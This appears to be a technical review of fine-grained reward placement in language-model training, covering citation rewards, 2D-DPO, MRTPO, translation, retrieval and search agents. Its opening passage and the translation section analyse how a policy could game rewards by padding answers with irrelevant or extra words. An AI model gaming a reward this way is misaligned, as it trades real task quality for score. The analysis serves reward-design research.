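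This follows from the reward formula. A policy that copies a true but irrelevant sentence from a passage earns 0.5 for accuracy and loses the relevance weight. At relevance weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the net reward is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If a comma splits the sentence into two irrelevant parts, the penalty applies twice and the net reward is −0.3, −0.1 and 0.1. Padding therefore earns more reward as the relevance weight falls, and without the relevance reward every true sentence earns 0.5, whatever its topic. Bonuses for correct reasoning steps have the same accumulation problem, which the relevance criterion limited here.

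Removing the accuracy reward made the answers shorter (78 tokens) and more relevant, but only 64.0% of their sentences were rated accurate, because the policy answered without using the passages.

Wu and colleagues present the weights as a way to suit users who want shorter or longer answers. In the table, however, the policy with the shortest answers was the least accurate of the three with a relevance reward, so a user who asked for brevity would also have got more errors.

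### The same scores, placed locally or at the end

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, isolated the effect of placement on a similar task, in which a model answers questions and cites the passages it relied on. They used three rewards:

- The end of the answer earns +0.2 for each key fact that the answer includes and −0.2 for each one it omits.
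- The end of each sentence earns +0.2 if the cited passages support the sentence and −0.2 if they don't.
- The closing bracket of each citation earns +0.2 if the citation helps to support its sentence and −0.2 if it doesn't.

In the control, the policy received the sum of all these scores at the last token. Both policies started from a LLaMA-2-7B model that had been trained on answers from ChatGPT.

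With PPO, local placement did better on nine of ten measures across three sets of questions, and the average gain over all ten was 1.1 points. On ASQA, one of the three sets, the share of citations that helped to support their sentences rose from 70.1% to 72.4%, and the share of key facts covered rose from 34.3% to 36.0%. Each set had only about 1,000 test questions, so many of the individual differences could be chance, but together they favour local placement. The effect is much smaller than in the toxicity experiment.

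The gap was wider when Huang and colleagues used the same rewards to choose training examples for the model to imitate. Picking the best continuations after every sentence worked better than picking the best of 16 complete answers. On the ELI5 dataset, the share of helpful citations was 55.0% with sentence-by-sentence choice and 49.0% with whole answers. This advantage comes from search, since the sentence-level method can discard a bad sentence and keep the good opening before it, so the result is weak evidence about how PPO assigns credit.

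### Sentence scores without reinforcement learning

In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) added rewards specific to both a place and a criterion to direct preference optimization (DPO). They had GPT-4o score every sentence in a preference dataset from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, with a separate prompt for each criterion so that one score wouldn't influence another. In their example answer about preparing for a hike, the instruction to lighten one's gear gets 2 for clarity and 3 for correctness, while the one about choosing a suitable route gets 4 for both.

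A weighted average turns the five scores into one number per sentence, $r_k$. If the shorter answer has $N$ sentences, the method takes the $N$ best sentences of the preferred answer and the $N$ worst of the rejected one, and pairs them up. The loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\sigma\left(\beta\, r_k^{w}\sum_{t \in k}\log\frac{\pi(y_t^w \mid x, y_{<t}^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^w \mid x, y_{<t}^w)} - \beta\, r_k^{l}\sum_{t \in k}\log\frac{\pi(y_t^l \mid x, y_{<t}^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^l \mid x, y_{<t}^l)}\right)\right]$$

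where $t \in k$ means the tokens of the $k$-th chosen sentence. With every $r_k$ equal to 1, each pair of sentences would contribute an ordinary DPO loss. A higher score makes training push harder on a sentence. This suits the preferred answer, but in the rejected answer it means that the worst sentences get the weakest push, unless the scores are first rescaled in a way that reverses their order.

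The table compares DPO, a version that scores sentences for helpfulness only (1D-DPO), and the full method. All figures are win rates in percent, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are corrected for length.

| Starting model | Benchmark | DPO | 1D-DPO | 2D-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 29.4 | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 29.1 | 31.1 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 25.9 | 26.7 | 27.0 |
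| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 31.7 | 31.8 | 32.1 |

The order is the same in every row, but the gaps are small. The margin of error on Arena-Hard is about two points either way, and adding the other four criteria to helpfulness never gained more than half a point. Li and colleagues found a larger effect with a Llama model that had only learned to imitate example answers. Its Arena-Hard win rate was 3.7% with DPO and 6.9% with 2D-DPO. They report no 1D-DPO result for that model, so the gain could come from scoring sentences, the extra criteria or both.

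The extra criteria may have added so little partly because the weighted average discards the differences between them. A clear but wrong sentence can get the same $r_k$ as a correct but muddled one, so the loss treats them alike. Wu and colleagues also add their criteria together, but they place the scores at different points in the text, so the policy can still get separate feedback on a false sentence and an irrelevant clause.

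### Locating each requirement with a trained model

Checklists make the problem harder because each prompt has its own requirements, and nobody can define a suitable unit for each one in advance. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) instead uses a second model, the discriminator, to score how relevant each token of an answer is to a given requirement, from 0 to 1. A strong language model labelled the discriminator's training data by marking the passages relevant to each requirement. Some of the training answers were deliberately bad, either because a language model had edited them to break a requirement or because they had been written without access to the requirement.

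For each requirement, a token's reward is its relevance to that requirement if the answer meets it, and minus that relevance if the answer fails. The method standardises these rewards within the answer, averages them over the requirements, and adds half the result to GRPO's usual advantage. When a prompt forbids the word "ride" and the answer uses it, the penalty falls mainly on that word and its neighbours.

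The first two columns of results give the percentage of prompts for which Qwen3-4B-Instruct met every requirement, on two benchmarks of detailed instructions. The third column gives its accuracy on another benchmark.

| Weight of each token | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 83.0 | 33.0 | 74.3 |
| Random | 70.4 | 33.0 | 61.8 |
| From the discriminator | 85.2 | 34.7 | 76.8 |

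Random weights did much worse than equal ones on two of the three benchmarks, as in Hu and colleagues' shuffling test. Accurate weights raised scores by around two points. The discriminator added 8.5% to computing time, excluding its own training.

Omissions are difficult for this approach. One prompt required the answer to start with "My Answer:", and the policy wrote only "Answer:". The discriminator gave almost no relevance to any token, since the missing word had no token to mark. Standardising then stretches relevances that range only from 0.01 to 0.02 to the same spread as relevances that range from 0 to 1, so small errors in the discriminator's output can become large differences in credit.

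### Finding the place by replaying the answer

The most recent method, multi-reward-to-token policy optimization (MRTPO), needs no second model or token labels. Zhai, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* in October 2026. MRTPO starts from GDPO's separately normalised advantages and determines which tokens should get more of each one.

The method relies on every verifier using information that can be written as text. Zhai and colleagues trained models to turn questions into SQL, the language of database queries, with three pass-or-fail rewards. The output must use the required format, the query must run, and its result must match that of a reference query. The corresponding texts are the formatting rules, the database's error message and the reference query. After the policy has written its answers and the verifiers have scored them, MRTPO takes four steps.

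1. It builds one prompt that includes the information for all the rewards, and for each reward $k$ another prompt that leaves out only that reward's information.
2. It feeds the finished answer to the policy after each prompt and records the policy's predictions for every token. The policy writes nothing new.
3. For each token it measures how far the two sets of predictions differ, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, $q_{k,t}$. This is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have no possible token in common.
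4. It turns the distances into weights, multiplies each reward's advantage by them, and adds up the results:

$$w_{k,t} = (1-\eta) + \eta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}, \qquad A_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k\, w_{k,t}$$

Here $\bar q_k$ is the average distance over the answer and $\eta$ is the share of the advantage allocated by relevance, set to 0.5 in the main experiments. A token of average relevance has a weight of 1, and no token's weight falls below 0.5. The weights average 1 over the answer, so the total credit from each reward stays the same. The method then limits the overall amount of redistribution and rescales the advantages over the batch.

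In one of Zhai and colleagues' examples, the answer has the right format and the query runs, but it uses "at least" (>=) where the question calls for "more than" (>). If six of the eight answers in the group have the right format, six run, and four match the reference, GDPO gives this answer +0.54 for format, +0.54 for running and −0.94 for the wrong result. Every token, including the wrong symbol, gets the total of +0.14.

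Suppose next that removing the reference query changes the prediction at ">=" five times as much as at an average token. The table shows the resulting advantages before the final adjustments.

| Token | Format relevance | Running relevance | Matching relevance | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A formatting tag | 5 | 0 | 0 | +0.14 | +1.42 |
| An average token | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
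| The symbol >= | 0 | 1 | 5 | +0.14 | −2.00 |

GDPO makes the mistake slightly more likely, while MRTPO makes it much less likely and still rewards the correct tag.

Self-distillation also replays answers with extra information, but it uses the resulting shift in predictions directly as the credit. In MRTPO, the verifier's score determines whether a reward's advantage is positive or negative, and the shift determines only where most of that advantage is assigned. A policy that misinterprets the reference query may therefore put a penalty in the wrong place, but it can't turn the penalty into a reward.

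MRTPO also differs from potential-based shaping because it multiplies advantages instead of adding terms that cancel out, so it can change the average update. In the example, the format reward has six times the weight of the matching reward at the tag, but only one sixth of its weight at ">=". If two criteria conflict, the balance between them varies from token to token.

### Does the replay find the right tokens?

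Zhai and colleagues tested this on instructions with requirements that apply to a known position in the text. For example, if an answer has to end with a certain phrase, the verifier checks only that phrase. With Qwen2.5-7B, the required phrase made up 4.4% of the tokens and received 39.6% of the distance. Across all satisfied requirements, the part the verifier checks made up 10.1% of the tokens and received 27.6% of the distance.

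So nearly three quarters of the distance fell on other tokens. At $\eta = 0.5$, the relevant tokens would have an average weight of about 1.9 and the others about 0.9, based on these figures. Each relevant token therefore gets roughly twice as much credit on average, which shifts credit moderately toward the relevant tokens but doesn't assign it precisely.

The replay handles omissions better than the trained discriminator did. When an answer lacked its required quotation marks, the distance moved to the opening token, where the first mark should have been. The replay can detect a missing token because its comparison covers all the tokens the policy might have written at a position.

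### Gains, spread and cost

MRTPO and GDPO calculate the same advantage for each reward, so comparing them isolates the effect of reward placement. The table gives average accuracy in percent over several benchmarks, followed by the standard deviation between training runs. There were three runs per method for SQL and five for instructions.

| Task | Model | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
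| SQL | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 65.37 ± 1.18 | 67.32 ± 1.66 | 68.60 ± 0.15 |
| SQL | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.93 ± 0.32 | 71.55 ± 0.27 | 73.15 ± 0.19 |
| Instructions | Qwen3-4B | 61.12 ± 0.34 | 61.37 ± 0.77 | 62.54 ± 0.32 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.54 ± 0.62 | 56.67 ± 0.77 | 57.36 ± 0.63 |

The gain of 1.60 points with the larger SQL model is several times the variation between runs, so it is unlikely to be luck. The gain of 1.17 points with Qwen3-4B is also fairly convincing. The gain of 1.28 points with the smaller SQL model is less than GDPO's standard deviation, and the gain of 0.69 points with Qwen2.5-7B is about the same size as the variation between runs. On a third task, calling software tools, MRTPO led GDPO by 0.1 to 1.6 points on two sets of tests with two models, mostly within the variation between runs. All six models improved on average, so a real but small effect is the most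 likely explanation.

Zhai and colleagues argue that the gain grows with the number of rewards, because more of the credit on each token comes from unrelated criteria. They cite gains of 2.4 and 3.2 points on IFBench after training on prompts with five to thirteen requirements each. But IFBench is the most favourable of their instruction benchmarks. Averaged across all of these benchmarks, the gains are no larger than those for SQL, which has only three rewards, and on MulDimIF the Qwen2.5-7B model scored 1.8 points lower than with GDPO.

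Two further runs with the larger SQL model help explain the improvement. When Zhai and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens of each answer, average accuracy fell to 71.03%, slightly below GDPO, so the positions matter. When they replayed the information from all the rewards together and used one set of weights for the combined advantage, accuracy was 72.56%, which retains about 1.0 of the 1.6 points MRTPO gained over GDPO. Most of the benefit therefore came from finding the tokens that matter for any of the rewards, and the remaining 0.6 points came from treating each reward separately. They report no spread for these variants, so the 0.6 points are uncertain.

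By contrast, CoRT, another method from 2026, scored slightly below GRPO on instructions, with 60.84% using Qwen3-4B and 56.36% using Qwen2.5-7B. CoRT compares predictions with and without the entire checklist and reweights the total advantage. A single set of weights may be less useful when a dozen requirements apply to different parts of the text, though CoRT differs from MRTPO in other ways too.

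The replay makes each training step 10% to 20% longer. Replaying every answer for every reward would take longer still, but MRTPO has no advantage to distribute when all answers in a group get the same score on a reward, so only 12% to 21% of the combinations needed a replay. With the larger SQL model, MRTPO passed GDPO's final accuracy at step 60 of 100. Even at 20% extra per step, those 60 steps take only as long as 72 GDPO steps.

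The speed-up was most visible in tool calling. After ten steps, the smaller model used the required format in 97% of test cases with MRTPO and 2% with GDPO. But GDPO wasn't far behind in training, where the format reward typically reached 0.8 after 19 steps, compared with 13 for MRTPO.

*CoCA*, also from October 2026, uses nearly the same procedure. It compares the policy's predictions with and without a single criterion in the prompt, but only for the few criteria on which an answer differs most from the rest of its group. Zhai and colleagues decided against adding one piece of information at a time because any extra text can change the predictions, whatever its content. Removing one piece from a prompt that contains all the others reduces this problem.

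Neither approach can assign a reward to specific parts of a response if showing its criterion to the policy doesn't change the policy's predictions. Zhai and colleagues give answer length as an example, where the advantage has to stay evenly spread. They tested only models with up to 7 billion parameters and rewards that a program can check, so it is unknown how well the replay works when a language model judges the criteria.

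## Tasks that determine which unit to reward

Unlike an answer's length, many errors belong to a particular part of the answer. Three questions help developers choose the unit to reward:

- Can anyone point to the part of the answer that contains the error?
- Can anyone assess that part before the policy has finished?
- Who, or what program, can make that judgement reliably?

| Task | Where errors occur | Early assessment | Judge | Unit |
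|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | In particular words | Often possible | A model that marks translation errors | Word |
| Document retrieval | At the first wrong token of an identifier | Possible at once | A program that has the right identifier | Token position |
| Search by an agent | In a search, or in the use of its results | Possible once the results arrive | A model that has the reference answer | Turn |
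| A joke | In how the parts fit together | Rarely possible | People who hear all of it | Whole answer |

### Translation: words and severity

A mistranslated word usually leaves the rest of the sentence intact, and some mistakes matter much more than others. xCOMET, a model that estimates translation quality, marks where each error occurs in a translation and classes it as minor, major or critical. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) turns these annotations into rewards for PPO.

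Suppose a French sentence says that a man took his medicine before dinner, and the policy translates it as "He took his drug after dinner". xCOMET might mark "drug" as a minor error and "after" as a major one. In the main experiments, a correct word received a reward of 8, a minor error 4, a major error 2 and a critical error 1, so "drug" would receive 4, "after" 2 and the other four words 8 each. Every token in a word receives that word's reward.

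For comparison, Ramos and colleagues also combined xCOMET's marks into a single score per translation. The table shows results on COMET22, another automatic quality measure. NLLB is a dedicated translation model, while Tower and Gemma are larger language models.

| Model and direction | Imitation only | One score per translation | Word scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, English to German | 87.18 | 87.10 | 88.27 |
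| NLLB, German to English | 87.22 | 87.21 | 87.91 |
| NLLB, English to French | 86.01 | 86.08 | 87.17 |
| NLLB, French to English | 88.22 | 88.31 | 88.46 |
| Tower, English to German | 72.18 | 72.41 | 74.66 |
| Gemma, English to German | 69.86 | 70.39 | 71.12 |

Word scores did best in every row. But COMET22 and xCOMET are related models and may miss the same errors, so human ratings are better evidence. Two professional translators rated German translations of 200 English passages from two policies, one trained on word scores and the other on xCOMET's overall score. The policies roughly tied, with 66.9 and 66.8 out of 100 from one translator and 56.1 and 57.6 from the other. In a second test, with Tower and a wider range of passage lengths, the policy trained on word scores averaged 82.6, a lead of 2.3 points. The lead was larger for long passages, where a single score carries less information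 about any one word.

The choice of weights mattered as much as the placement. This table shows English-to-French results for five sets of weights.

| Weights | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in translation research | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| Right or wrong only | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| Gradual, positive | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Gradual, negative | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |
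| Steep, never negative | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |

With the standard weights, word scores did slightly worse than the single score (86.08). Ramos and colleagues credit the success of their own weights to the gradual steps, but the negative weights also rise gradually and didn't improve on imitation alone. The positive weights also reward every extra word, even a badly wrong one, which could encourage padding. Ramos and colleagues expect PPO's limit on the size of each update to reduce that risk.

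In English-to-French translation, word scores raised BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, from 45.8 to 46.6. But chrF, which does the same for character sequences, fell from 67.6 to 60.1. This mismatch is hard to explain. The fall in chrF was similar under all five sets of weights, but did not occur to the same degree in translation between English and German.

Rewarding parts of a translation didn't help when the metric was poor. When Ramos and colleagues used BLEU this way, NLLB scored 87.15 in English-to-German translation, against 87.31 with one BLEU score at the end. xCOMET is a better metric, but it takes about 400 times as long per token as BLEU.

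xCOMET marks finished translations. Feng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *MT-RewardTree*, instead trained a model to judge the next token while the translation is still incomplete. They built its training data from pairs of alternatives:

1. A translation model proposes its two most likely next tokens.
2. It completes the translation three times from each token.
3. COMETKiwi, a quality model that needs no reference translation, scores the six results.
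4. The token with the higher average wins, and the process continues from there.

Feng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on these pairs with DPO and used its log ratios as token rewards. The model picked the better next token 66.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a model trained on ordinary pairs of whole translations and 50% for guessing. The labels come from COMETKiwi, with only three completions per token, so some of the apparent mistakes may be label errors.

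The same model picked the better of two complete translations 86.3% of the time when they shared an opening, but only 62.8% of the time when they were unrelated translations of the same sentence. An existing model for ranking translations scored 77.8% on the unrelated pairs. Learning to choose between continuations evidently doesn't teach a model to rank finished texts. Feng and colleagues used their model to steer translation during generation and to select among candidates, which suits a model trained to judge next steps.

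### Document retrieval: one wrong token

In generative retrieval, a model finds a document by writing out the document's identifier, such as its title and web address. *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how much a pharmacy technician earns. The right identifier is "pharmacy technician salaries www.glassdoor.com". Before the first token, 8,980 continuations are possible. After "pharmacy", eight remain, and after the next token, three. A policy that starts with a different word can't reach the right document, whatever tokens follow.

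The error is therefore the first token that differs from the right identifier, and a program can detect it immediately. But the program must be given the right document, and it will count any other useful document as a mistake.

Zhao and colleagues' method, TCA, gives each position its own reward. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the right identifier $y^*$, and TCA stores its internal state $h_t^*$ just before each token. During training, TCA compares these with the policy's own states $h_t$:

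$$r_t = \cos(h_t, h_t^*) + 2 \cdot \mathbb{1}[y = y^*]$$

The cosine is 1 when the two states point in the same direction. The second term adds 2 at every position if the whole identifier is correct. Each token beyond the correct identifier's length gets −0.5 instead. The policy generates eight identifiers per query, and GRPO compares each reward with the rewards at the same position in the other seven.

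These definitions do not properly credit the first token, which is the most important one. Before that token the policy has read only the query, so its state is the same for all eight identifiers, and only the bonus for a perfect match can separate them. If one identifier is right, its first token gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other first tokens get −0.38, including "pharmacy" in an identifier that went wrong later. If none is right, the first token gets no credit. A wrong first token changes the state that follows it, but the GRPO version attributes the lower similarity to the second token instead of the first.

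TCA still improved results. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the right document ranked first. The identifiers were numerical codes for Natural Questions, and titles and web addresses for MS MARCO, a set of web searches.

| Training | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.11 | 42.26 |
| GRPO, one reward per identifier | 39.10 | 48.80 |
| GRPO, one reward per position | 39.60 | 50.02 |

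Reinforcement learning with any reward produced most of the improvement, and scoring by position added 0.5 and 1.2 points. Restricting the policy to valid identifiers during training helped more than scoring by position did. Without that restriction, training with position rewards reached only 45.18% on Natural Questions. In the pharmacy example, training raised the probability of the opening "pharmacy" from 0.52 to 0.86 and moved the right document from ninth place to first.

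Zhao and colleagues also tried TCA with PPO, which can pass later rewards back to earlier tokens. This should handle the first token better, but PPO put the right document first less often than GRPO in all four settings they tested. They suspect the value model had trouble learning from partial identifiers. They also describe a method from another 2026 system, OneSearch-V2, that rewards each position according to whether the identifier is correct up to that point. This method follows the structure of the errors more directly, but they didn't test it against TCA.

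### Agents: turns and tool calls

In each turn, an agent reasons and then acts, for instance by searching the web or running a program, and the environment responds. The response marks a natural boundary between turns and often gives the first evidence of whether the action was useful. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, Zhang (2026) puts typical software repair tasks at 20 to more than 100 turns and at least 100,000 tokens.

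Suppose the agent is asked which river flows through the town where Johannes Kepler was born. It starts with a 30% chance of success.

| Turn | Chance of success afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for Kepler's life and finds a page that names the towns of birth and death | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Mistakes Regensburg, where Kepler died, for the birthplace and searches for its river | 0.2 | −0.4 |
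| Notices the mistake and searches for Weil der Stadt, the birthplace | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| Answers "the Würm" | 1.0 | +0.1 |

If other attempts at the question failed, GRPO would give all four turns, including the misreading, the same positive advantage. If the agent had never noticed its mistake and had answered "the Danube" in the third turn, GRPO would penalise the useful first search along with the other turns, while turn-level credit would still give that search +0.3.

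The chances in the middle column are hard to find out. In mathematics, a program can restart a solution from any step, but an agent's environment may be impossible to restore because a website has changed or a payment has gone through. Zhang adds that a failed action can reflect a bad decision, missing information or a reasonable attempt to learn more. The misreading was a bad decision, because the page gave the right town. If the page had left out the birthplace, the same wrong answer would partly reflect missing information.

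Zhang also proves that when part of the environment is hidden, it may be impossible to tell from a record of what the agent read, did and achieved whether an action helped or hurt. The reliable test is to restore the situation and try a different action. Most turn-level methods estimate the action's effect instead. Turn-PPO treats each response and the environment's reply as one step of PPO. GiGPO finds states that several attempts reached and compares what the agent did next in each. IGPO measures how much each turn raises the estimated probability of success.

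Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, base their estimate on the documents that the agent has found. Their method, ECA, shows a frozen copy of the policy only the question $x$ and the documents $D$, and measures how likely it finds each token of the reference answer $y^*$:

$$\Phi(D) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log \pi(y^*_\ell \mid x, D, y^*_{<\ell})$$

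$L$ is the length of the reference answer in tokens. Leaving out the agent's reasoning and queries stops it from earning credit by mentioning likely answers in them. Search $k$ gets the total change from just before that search to the end of the attempt, divided by 6 to keep the numbers small.

In Wang and colleagues' example, $\Phi$ starts at −8 and three searches take it to −4, −7 and −7, which are changes of +4, −3 and 0. The first search gets (−7 + 8)/6, or about +0.17, the second gets −0.5 and the third gets 0. An alternative version limits each change to between −2 and +2 before adding them up. The first search then gets (2 − 2 + 0)/6 = 0, although it found the most useful document.

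ECA compares these numbers across eight attempts at the same question and withholds positive credit from a search that finds nothing new. It then raises or lowers GRPO's advantage by at most 0.2 for the tokens of each search and the reasoning before it. Since $\Phi$ isn't reset to zero at the end, this is more than potential-based shaping. The policy also earns credit for finding good evidence when its answer is wrong. ECA gave some credit in 97.8% of the groups in which all eight answers were wrong, where GRPO alone would have provided no learning signal.

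The table shows the percentage of the agent's answers that exactly matched the reference, for Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The first two columns are averages over seven sets of questions answered from Wikipedia. The last two cover 816 questions about news articles, which the models answered without further training.

| Training | Wikipedia, 3B | Wikipedia, 7B | News, 3B | News, 7B |
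|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.19 | 37.82 | 80.02 | 82.84 |
| RLOO | 35.43 | 40.56 | 83.46 | 88.11 |
| GiGPO | 36.96 | 41.09 | 65.93 | 87.25 |
| ECA | 38.22 | 42.62 | 82.48 | 89.22 |

On the Wikipedia questions, ECA's lead over GRPO grew from 1.0 point with the smaller model to 4.8 with the larger one. But GRPO barely improved with the larger model, which suggests its run went badly. ECA's lead over RLOO, which also gives one score per attempt, was 2.1 points with the larger model.

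The score depended on which part of the attempt received credit. In tests of the alternative version with the smaller model, crediting the search and the reasoning before it gave 38.05%. Crediting only the words of the query gave 35.27%, below GRPO, and spreading credit for the first search over the whole attempt gave 36.42%. Wang and colleagues explain that the agent decides what to search for while it reasons, so a unit that contains only the query leaves out that decision.

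ECA can undervalue a document that supplies an intermediate fact. Kepler's biography names the town but not the river, so by itself it may not make "Würm" more likely. Counting later gains helps, because the first search then gets credit for the progress it made possible. ECA also can't detect the misreading directly, since it scores what the agent found and not what the agent concluded from it.

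An agent can also be rewarded over units other than the turn. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) groups credit by each segment's function instead of its position in time. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) rewards the whole attempt for sending several queries at once and for extracting the answer from the results, but only if the final answer is at least partly right. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) supports narrower credit on statistical grounds, because routine turns add noise but no useful signal when training uses a single score.

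### When quality belongs to the whole

The set-up of a joke is often unfunny on purpose. Rewarding each sentence for how funny it is would penalise the set-up and teach the policy to write a string of quips. If the joke fails, a writer could often fix it by changing either the set-up or the punchline, so there may be no fact about which one caused the failure.

The value of a step in a plot or proof also depends on the whole. A clue in a detective story may look irrelevant until the last chapter, so scoring each paragraph for relevance would train the policy to leave it out. A proof by contradiction starts with a false assumption, which a correctness score for each line could penalize. A proof can also have only valid lines and still fail to reach the result.

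An estimate of how likely a half-told joke is to succeed can still reduce noise in training, but it doesn't measure whether the set-up is good in itself. For such tasks, it is safer to have people compare complete versions and to keep local rewards for local faults, such as spelling mistakes.

### What "adaptability" means

Claims that finer rewards make a model more adaptable can mean that it adapts better to new constraints, new domains or changed user priorities. Each of these needs a separate test, and few of the studies ran any such tests.

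In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a new constraint by cutting the number of turns. The next table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of eight attempts. FrozenLake is a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, and BFCL tests the use of software functions.

| Training | FrozenLake, quarter of the turns | FrozenLake, all turns | BFCL, quarter of the turns | BFCL, all turns |
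|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 61.6 | 3.0 | 26.4 |
| GRPO | 28.7 | 72.4 | 2.5 | 30.2 |
| GiGPO | 38.4 | 76.5 | 3.4 | 31.3 |
| GRPO with varied turn limits | 37.6 | 73.5 | 8.5 | 30.8 |

GRPO helped only when the agent had plenty of turns. Zhu and colleagues found that it had mainly improved recovery from errors, which takes extra turns. In FrozenLake, the trained model chose a better move than the untrained one only 42.8% of the time from the same ordinary position, but 65.7% of the time after a deliberate mistake.

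GiGPO's finer credit removed this weakness in FrozenLake but not in BFCL. In FrozenLake, a program can calculate the exact value of every move, which is not possible in BFCL, and rewards based on those values also helped under tight limits. The FrozenLake result also depended on the model. With Qwen3-8B and all turns available, GiGPO reached 71.5%, below GRPO's 78.0%. Varying the turn limit during training, with one score per attempt, helped on both tasks.

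Wang and colleagues tested their agents on a new domain by moving them from Wikipedia to news articles. With the larger model, ECA led RLOO by 2.1 points on Wikipedia and 1.1 points (nine questions) on news. With the smaller model, it led by 2.8 points on Wikipedia but trailed by 1.0 on news. Turn-level credit made the agent better at searching, and some of that improvement carried over to news, but the agent didn't adapt better than one trained on a single score. Ramos and colleagues tested on newer texts partly because Tower had seen the older test set in training, so this was more a precaution against contamination than a test of adaptation.

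None of these translation, retrieval and agent experiments varied what the user wanted. Wu and colleagues varied the weights on their three criteria, but they trained a new policy for each setting. Their results show what a developer can obtain by retraining, but not whether finer rewards help an already trained model respond when a user asks for something different.
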